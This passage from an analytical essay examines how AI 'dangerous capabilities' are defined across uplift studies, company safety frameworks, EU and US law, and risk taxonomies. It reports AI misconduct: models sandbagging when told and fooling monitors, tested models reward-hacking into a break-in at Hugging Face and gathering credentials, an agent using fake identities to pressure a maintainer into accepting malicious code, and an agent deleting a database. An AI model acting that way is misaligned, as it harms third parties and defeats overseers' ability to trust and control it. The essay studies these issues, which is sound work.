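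Later work has made the result look more like a limitation of the 2025 models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. These scores are close to the result for protocol writing and suggest that AI helped novices much more with computer tasks than with lab work.

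But some of the failures in the lab began with mistakes made earlier, at the computer. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. Sixty participants had got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having made the right choices, but only 12 succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt, and another four had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

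Choosing materials is a purely computational problem, and the models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. A study of the AI group alone also can't show how much a newer model would help beyond what the internet provides. Still, these findings are a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

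The remaining barriers may also be lower than they seem. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is poor protection. The trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

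The virology skills of mid-2025 models were at most mildly dangerous when judged by uplift to novices, but they were a warning when judged by ability. The warning seems to have been useful, because a developer who waits for a trial to show a large effect may act too late. Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and that safeguards can take months to develop. He separates when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. A measure of ability suits the decision about when to start, while a measure of uplift suits the decision about when safeguards must be reliable.

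### Situational awareness

Situational awareness is the hardest of the nine capabilities to fit into the uplift view, because it harms nobody by itself. A model's ability to tell which company trained it, or whether it is being tested, does not bring anyone closer to a weapon. It is dangerous because a misaligned system could use it to behave well under test and differently after release.

There is some evidence that models can hide their capabilities during tests, but less that they do so unprompted. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and that they can deliberately do badly when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. The institute had not yet found a model doing this unprompted during its tests.

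The uplift view can include situational awareness if the model itself is the actor, which CSIS allows for. Situational awareness then weakens the constraint of human oversight. But the definition also requires a credible path to harm, which exists only if the model might have goals its developers did not intend. An analyst who thinks such goals are unlikely would leave situational awareness off the list, while Shevlane and colleagues would keep it because their heuristic assumes the model is misaligned.

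The case for counting situational awareness as a dangerous capability is stronger than the case against, regardless of how likely misalignment is. If a model can recognise a test, its low scores are weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, so situational awareness makes the other eight capabilities harder to check.

### Abilities that also serve defence and science

Most dangerous capabilities are dual-use. A programmer who wants to repair a software weakness first has to find it, and so does an attacker. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that AI's skill at finding weaknesses could eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders can find and patch them more effectively than attackers can find and exploit them. In an early sign of the benefits, CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown weaknesses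 in real software and produced 11 patches.

In biology, skills that could help someone cause harm also help with medicine and basic research. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, such as interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI wants models to do well on it because that would speed up research, including research into disease. But an agent that could explain to a student why an experiment had failed could probably do the same for someone trying to make a poison.

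The need for expertise has limited the misuse of some of these tools. The research organisation RAND describes specialised biological design tools as generally hard for non-experts to use, and warns that AI agents may erode this barrier by operating the tools for them. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The work required expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do, but it represents a new ability for well-equipped laboratories.

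Trained scientists are also the people whose intentions are hardest to judge from their questions. A novice who asks how to grow a dangerous virus stands out, but some virologists do this as part of their job. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for biological research that worried the company, and says that Anthropic blocked them. Trials with novices do not measure how much AI helps trained scientists, and Righetti thinks researchers should start piloting studies of experts now.

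An ability that helps defenders can still be dangerous, because the benefits and harms may fall on different people. A bank with a good security team can use AI to find and repair its weaknesses, while a small hospital with old software may only become easier to attack. It is clearer to call the ability dangerous and then ask, as CSIS recommends, whether it also strengthens defence. If it does, restricting access may be better than removing the ability, because defenders could then use it first.

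Timing also affects how dangerous a capability is. The AI Security Institute expects that as a given level of ability gets cheaper, ensuring that every system with that ability has safeguards will become harder. But strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can delay harmful uses, and the institute calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer". The value of a buffer depends on how long the defence takes to prepare. A few months may be enough to patch widely used software, but developing, testing and manufacturing a new vaccine usually takes longer.

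## How company frameworks and laws set the threshold

A developer that wants safeguards ready in time needs a rule for when to start building them. The usual rule is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies, lists such thresholds first among the features the policies share.

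*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as laws that built on company frameworks. The two American laws set the threshold in a different place from the frameworks, however, because they mostly describe a disaster, while the frameworks mostly describe what a model can do.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

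Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds, which cover AI systems that could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse
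- carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, given that people rely on the systems heavily and give them wide access to sensitive assets
- fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself

Anthropic calls its thresholds "capability or usage" thresholds because meeting one can depend on how a model is used as well as on what it can do. For example, a model that never left a sealed test environment might have all the skill needed for sabotage and still not meet the sabotage threshold, because nobody would be relying on it. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyber-offence or persuasion.

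For the first kind of weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to keep at least its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls. It also says every frontier developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model.

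Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. GovAI explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead with a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin counts the change against the company, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary flexibility. Both have a point, but a threshold is a weaker safeguard if the company may cross it without stopping, even for a sensible reason.

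The automated-research threshold has been the hardest to define. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years of progress happening in one, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

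Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by the same amount, so overall progress stays steady. Anthropic excluded these cases because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had published an account of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, saying that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the definition counts a doubling that the company expects as well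 as one it observes. Since a company can therefore meet the threshold before its newest model does, the threshold measures the speed of a research programme more than the ability of any model.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI selects risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

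OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds for each category. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

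Critical systems also need safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not yet specified them, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary of the changes. A single capability can require several kinds of protection. According to the summary, High cyber capability triggers security controls, safeguards against misuse when outsiders use the model, and probably safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

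A model can trigger a response before anyone shows that it has a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical roughly means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Acting when the capability can't be ruled out seems right, because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. But as tests become less conclusive, more models will count as possibly dangerous, and the threshold will do less to distinguish them.

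Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. These are levels at which, "absent mitigation measures", models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, according to Google as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). They cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for misalignment and machine-learning research.

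Google DeepMind's critical level for harmful manipulation covers models whose manipulative capabilities people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before external launch (Google DeepMind, 2025). For models advanced at AI research, it extends this review to large-scale internal use. In April 2026, it also added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

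OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion. It moved persuasion risks out of its framework and handles them through rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may agree that persuasion can be harmful but disagree about whether measuring the model is the best way to control it. Persuasion is harder to test than hacking because success depends on the listener, so Google DeepMind has run studies with human participants.

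*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, praises the new levels and stronger security standard but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. The same is largely true of the other two frameworks. Anthropic decides whether its own thresholds have been crossed, but it must bring in an outside reviewer when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits important information.

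### The European code

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The capability threshold isn't tied to a particular ability or harm, and it rises as the best models improve.

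The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber-offence and harmful manipulation.

The code separates these risks from their sources, and it divides the sources into three groups:

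- Capabilities include offensive cyber skills, long-horizon planning, automated AI research, evasion of human oversight, and the ability to recognise a test.
- Propensities include misalignment with human intentions, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and unreliable performance.
- Affordances and other sources include the tools and infrastructure a model can reach, how widely the developer releases it, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

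Most of the nine abilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023 are among the capabilities listed in the code. In safety engineering terms, the code treats a capability as a contributor to risk rather than a risk in itself.

Yet capabilities come first when signatories decide how much risk to accept. For each of the four risks, a company must define levels in terms of what models can do, and it may add propensities or estimates of risk. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company plans for the next one. This is a sensible compromise, because testers can often measure capabilities in advance, but a list of risk sources limited to capabilities would miss the danger from a model with moderate skills that controls a power grid.

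### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by its result. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

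- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

In the weapons case, the likely attacker is a person, while in the other two the AI system itself acts. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital network and approved every step, the attack would have human supervision and so seems to fall outside the definition, even though OpenAI's cyber threshold would cover the model's ability. The definition also requires a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as thousands of small frauds.

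SB 53 defines how large a catastrophe must be but leaves companies to decide which AI capabilities could cause one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

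That arrangement draws on developers' knowledge of their models, but it gives them a reason to promise little. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" more broadly in its own policy, for threats such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Mowshowitz relays Calvin's complaint that this document is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

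The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Operations are easy to count, and a developer knows the total before testing begins. But if better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, a model below the threshold can be just as dangerous.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through either a CBRN weapon or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

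Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments replaced most of the text with California's, including the figure of 50 people, and removed the ban on release. The amended law takes effect in 2027. The original bill was the only one of these American texts to tie a prohibition directly to the risk of disaster. It would have been hard to apply because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a first catastrophe.

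### Ability, outcome and actor

| Text | What defines the danger | Who could act | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Ability, sometimes with heavy use or faster research | Novices, expert teams, the AI system | "Catastrophic"; for new weapons, comparable to COVID-19 |
| OpenAI's framework | Ability | Mainly people; also the AI system | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
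| Google DeepMind's framework | Ability | People who misuse the model, the AI system | "Severe" |
| EU code | Ability, propensity and surroundings | People, the AI system | Significant effects on the EU, with no casualty figure |
| SB 53 | Outcome, through three kinds of conduct | People with expert-level help, the AI system | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Outcome, through weapons or autonomous crime | People with weapons, the AI system | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion |

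All the casualty figures are far below the million deaths that mark the top severity level in the Delphi study. A low figure suits SB 53 because the law mostly requires publishing plans and reporting incidents, which is a small burden for a large company. OpenAI's higher figure makes sense for a rule that can delay a release.

Several of these texts include some form of uplift, and they all measure it against a baseline that leaves out recent AI models. If testers instead compared each new model with the best one already on the market, each might add only a little, and novices could eventually gain enough help to build a weapon without any developer crossing a threshold. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in substantially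 similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

### When safety depends on what a model can't do

A developer can also use these thresholds to argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, without showing that it is aligned or that its safeguards work. Anthropic's policy on sabotage allows the first safety case to be fairly simple and to "rely heavily on capability limitations".

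Anthropic made such an argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covers models up to 15 July. The report supports its overall assessment with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that if it existed, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

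Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

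METR's agreement is therefore narrower than the word "low" suggests. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a model could carry out catastrophic sabotage at 1%, the chance that it would try if it could at 20%, and the chance that monitoring would then fail to stop it at 30%. The overall chance is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06%. If the chance that a later model has the ability is 90%, the overall chance rises to 5.4%, even though the model is no more likely to try and the monitoring is just as good. To bring it back to 0.06%, the developer would have to reduce the product of the other two chances by a factor of 90.

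In practice, those factors would probably get worse too. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests and avoiding monitors. Anthropic's report lists both problems among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic's policy calls for more evidence, including evidence that models' access is tightly limited, that they are closely monitored, and that they seem to lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

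It is also becoming harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling out its automated-research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure as they improved.

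Arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability requires an upper limit on what the model can do, but tests tend to establish only a lower limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November with much greater access to Anthropic's data, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are consistent because a warning should come before the danger, but they leave little time to replace the argument from inability with a better one.

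Both METR reviews assess the models Anthropic had by mid-July, and their conclusions do not carry over to later models. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A slower pace would give developers more time to gather the evidence about alignment and safeguards that they will need once they can no longer argue that their models are too weak to do much harm.

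## How dangerous capabilities differ from misuse, misalignment and accidents

METR's reviewers could treat the abilities and tendencies of Anthropic's models and the company's safeguards as separate factors in one estimate, but anyone compiling a catalogue of AI risks has to file each risk under a heading. A model that is good at breaking into computers could go under misuse, misalignment or accidents. The AI Risk Repository has a separate entry for dangerous capabilities, which the Delphi panel rated alongside the others. The entry is useful for deciding what to test and guard, but it overlaps so much with neighbouring entries that its rating is hard to interpret.

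### How the researchers built the repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, tried to organize existing lists of AI risks, in which the same words often meant different things. They searched academic databases, asked the authors they found there to suggest other documents, and checked which works the documents cited and which cited them. This produced 43 documents, and the team had added 22 more by March 2025. They extracted 1,612 risks from these 65 documents.

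The researchers started with the existing classification that best fit the risks and tried to place every risk in it. When some did not fit, they revised the categories and tried again, until every risk in the database fit a category.

The source documents used some headings that named a cause, such as humans creating dangerous AI by mistake, and others that named a hazard or harm, such as the use of AI to make weapons. Slattery and colleagues therefore built two taxonomies. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

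Their results suggest that a scheme based only on causes would leave out many risks. They attributed 39% of the risks to humans and 41% to AI systems, but the remaining 20% had some other cause or an ambiguous one. For 31% of the risks, the original author did not make clear whether the outcome was intentional. For example, an author who warns that a model could design toxins may not say who would ask it to, or whether anyone would.

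Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its author had presented it. This kept the database faithful to its sources, but it also meant that an author's phrasing could determine a risk's category. For example, one author might warn that criminals will use AI to write malware, and another that AI systems are gaining the ability to write it. Both may have the same danger in mind, but the first warning would naturally go under misuse and the second under dangerous capabilities.

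### Three neighbouring definitions

Subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", belongs to the domain for malicious actors and misuse. It covers using AI systems to develop cyber weapons, such as cheaper and more effective malware, and to develop new weapons or improve existing ones, including lethal autonomous weapons and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. It also covers using weapons to cause mass harm.

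The repository classifies misalignment under subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". This subdomain covers AI systems that act in conflict with ethical standards or with human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users. Humans may introduce such behaviour during design and development, for example through reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, or goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Under the repository's definition, a misaligned system may also use dangerous capabilities, such as manipulation, deception or situational awareness, to seek power, spread copies of itself or achieve other goals.

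Subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers AI systems that develop, gain access to, or are given capabilities that increase their potential to cause mass harm. It lists deception, weapons development and acquisition, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. Shevlane and colleagues list the same eight plus long-horizon planning. Under the subdomain's definition, these capabilities can lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI systems, or failures in the AI system.

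The difference is clearest in the verbs. Somebody *uses* an AI system under 4.2, the system *acts* under 7.1, and it only has to *possess* an ability under 7.2. Accidents have no subdomain of their own, and the nearest is 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions. The same domain therefore includes both systems with too little ability and systems with too much of certain kinds.

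The definitions also overlap. The definition of 7.2 includes misuse and misalignment as routes to harm, and the definition of 7.1 includes dangerous capabilities as something a misaligned system might use. Few earlier authors had this problem, because most did not list capabilities separately. Slattery and colleagues found 7.2 risks in 25% of their documents, weapons and cyberattacks in 57%, and misalignment in 48%.

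### A rule for sorting them

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the Delphi study and, in a footnote, adds a rule for separating dangerous capabilities from weapons and cyberattacks. Harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could occur through any of misuse, misalignment or accident. The paper gives no similar rule for misalignment, but the natural extension is that harm belongs under 7.1 if it requires a system that acts against its designers' or users' goals.

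The rule is harder to apply than it looks because it doesn't specify whether to sort particular events or general kinds of harm. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a bank's network. The attack seems to belong under weapons and cyberattacks because a human was behind it. But a misaligned system could also shut down a bank's network, so this kind of harm seems to belong under dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues' own examples have this problem, with "designing bioweapons" listed under weapons and cyberattacks and "weapons design" under dangerous capabilities.

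If the rule applied to kinds of harm, 4.2 would be almost empty, because an AI system acting alone could in principle cause most of the harms a person could cause with it. The rule works better if 4.2 covers what people do with AI, 7.1 covers what misaligned systems do, and 7.2 covers the abilities themselves, whatever might lead to their use.

The panellists probably did not have the rule. Saeri and colleagues report that participants saw standardised definitions of each subdomain before rating it, and mention no further instructions on how to separate the categories. The panel finished in November 2025, and the paper with the footnote came out in June 2026.

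The panellists' comments also suggest that they did not separate abilities from attacks. The supplement prints five comments under dangerous capabilities, and all five mention weapons, cyber operations or bioengineering. These are not a random sample, because the researchers chose them partly for being typical and partly for being distinct from one another. But one would expect such comments from people who had read a definition that includes weapons development and malicious actors.

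Many panellists had little reason to separate dangerous capabilities from weapons and cyberattacks, because they rated only the subjects in which they claimed expertise. 120 people rated dangerous capabilities and 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks, so at least 36 rated the first but not the second. If those people had left bioweapon attacks out of their estimate for dangerous capabilities, they would have had no other category in which to count them.

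The paper is inconsistent about whether the categories overlap. In the supplement, Saeri and colleagues explain that the repository's designers meant its taxonomy to be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", which mattered because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. In the footnote, they write that the two categories "overlap in practice" and that Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant category rather than treating the categories as mutually exclusive.

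These statements are partly compatible. Slattery and colleagues could give each entry in their database a single category even though the categories overlap. But the panellists were estimating the harm from everything a category covers, and assigning each entry to one category doesn't stop two experts from counting the same attack under different headings.

The supplement also contains two versions of the definition of misalignment, with cause and effect reversed. In the list of definitions, misaligned behaviour may *result in* an AI system using dangerous capabilities. In the version printed above the panellists' comments, it may *result from* an AI system using them.

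### Six cases

The table uses the more workable version of the rule, which sorts harmful acts by who or what caused them and sorts abilities separately.

| Case | Did a person direct the harm? | Best category | Also plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a bioweapon | Yes | Weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities, for the model's ability |
| Armies use AI-enhanced drones | Yes | Weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities, from the definition alone |
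| OpenAI models under test compromise Hugging Face | No | Misalignment for the conduct, dangerous capabilities for the skill | Accident |
| Claude Mythos 5 targets real people during a test | No | Misalignment | Dangerous capabilities, accident |
| A coding agent deletes a database | No | Lack of robustness | Misalignment, if it ignored an instruction |
| A capable model has harmed nobody | No harm so far | Dangerous capabilities | None |

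In the bioweapon case, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, so the attack belongs under weapons and cyberattacks. The model's ability to help belongs under dangerous capabilities, because a misaligned system could use the same knowledge. Such a system would probably need people to do the laboratory work, but it might hire technicians who did not know the purpose of the work and so would not be using AI as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues say the bioweapon case plausibly belongs in both categories. That seems right, but it means the same deaths can be counted in both estimates.

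The drone case comes from a panellist who said that AI-enhanced drone warfare had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The panellist gave this as a reason for rating *dangerous capabilities* as already causing severe harm, though the range is too wide to be much use as an estimate. Armies choose to deploy these drones, the definition of 4.2 mentions lethal autonomous weapons, and the footnote gives deploying such weapons as an example for that category, so under the rule the panellist chose the wrong heading. The choice is defensible based on the definition of 7.2 alone. The panellist may also have found it odd to put a soldier defending a city under "malicious actors".

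### Two tests that reached real targets

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify because OpenAI, which was testing the models involved, did not want the attack. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test of hacking skill, for which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Fortune (2026) pointed out the next day that the models were not pursuing a goal they had chosen themselves. On that view, the incident looks like an accident in which a company gave powerful software a badly contained task.

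OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, makes misalignment more plausible. It describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and as dangerous actions that no human directed. The main driver was reward hacking, which the definition of 7.1 names. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack might be unauthorised, but it went ahead. Others abandoned their own tasks and began to gather access and credentials that might help the group. Fortune's point does not rule out classifying the incident as misalignment, because under 7.1 a system's goal can come from a human as long as the system's behaviour conflicts with what its designers or users want.

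Human error contributed too. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. An internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant it was.

Cheating on a test led to a break-in at another company because of the models' capabilities, as well as misalignment and error. According to OpenAI, most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. A weaker model with the same tendency would probably have found a shortcut like that or failed. These models had the skills to do much more, and a criminal could have used the same skills. CSIS says that dangerous capability and misalignment converged in this incident, but that each can occur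 without the other. A model may obediently help a malicious user, or it may break a rule while trying to help. The damage at Hugging Face was far short of mass harm, but the incident is good evidence that the models had a capability that could contribute to it.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case from the same month. The institute tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions the institute catalogued. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

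Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so this was not misuse. Nor was it an escape, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Mistakes in the set-up played a part, because some instructions misled the agent into treating the challenge as unsolvable within the intended task. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, which makes it harder to call the episode a simple accident.

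In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. This affects the classification because an agent that mistakes its victims for characters in an exercise is not knowingly harming anyone. AISI replayed the scenario for an October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often, which favours classifying the incident as misalignment.

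The AISI case is weaker evidence of a dangerous capability than the Hugging Face case. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a capability requires reliable success, and the agent's most serious attempts at deception failed. The test mainly showed that the model had a propensity to try to deceive real people when it was struggling with a task. But the institute says the attempts came close to succeeding in several cases, so a somewhat more capable model with the same propensity could be much more dangerous.

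### A deleted database and an unused model

Another panellist, writing about misalignment, cited a story then circulating on social media about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database. The panellist argued that the agent was pursuing a subtask of its own, which conflicted with what the people in charge wanted. Misalignment would be a reasonable label if the agent had ignored an instruction to leave the live database alone. If it mistook the live database for a test copy, it made an error, and 7.3 fits better.

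A panellist estimated that an agent deleting a database table might cost a small company perhaps thousands of dollars, then imagined the same thing happening to a government database of airline passengers. The second deletion would do far more harm but require no more skill. Neither case involves a dangerous capability, because deleting a table takes a single command and the damage depends on what the agent has permission to touch.

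The same panellist gave a second example, in which an AI system running laboratory experiments creates a damaging virus while trying to solve a human problem, and lets it leak. This could also be an error, but only a system able to create such a virus could make it. Dangerous capabilities therefore differ from ordinary accidents in where the scale of the harm comes from. In the database case, it comes from the access people gave the system, while in the laboratory case it comes largely from what the system can make.

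The last case is a model that could plan a serious attack on a power company. It fits only under 7.2, because nobody has used it for harm, which would put it under 4.2, and it has not acted against anyone's goals, which would put it under 7.1. It is the best argument for a separate category, but it is also the case where the word "risk" is most doubtful.

### The argument for a separate category

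The argument for listing dangerous capabilities separately has three premises:

1. A single ability can be a precondition for harm through misuse, misalignment and accidents.
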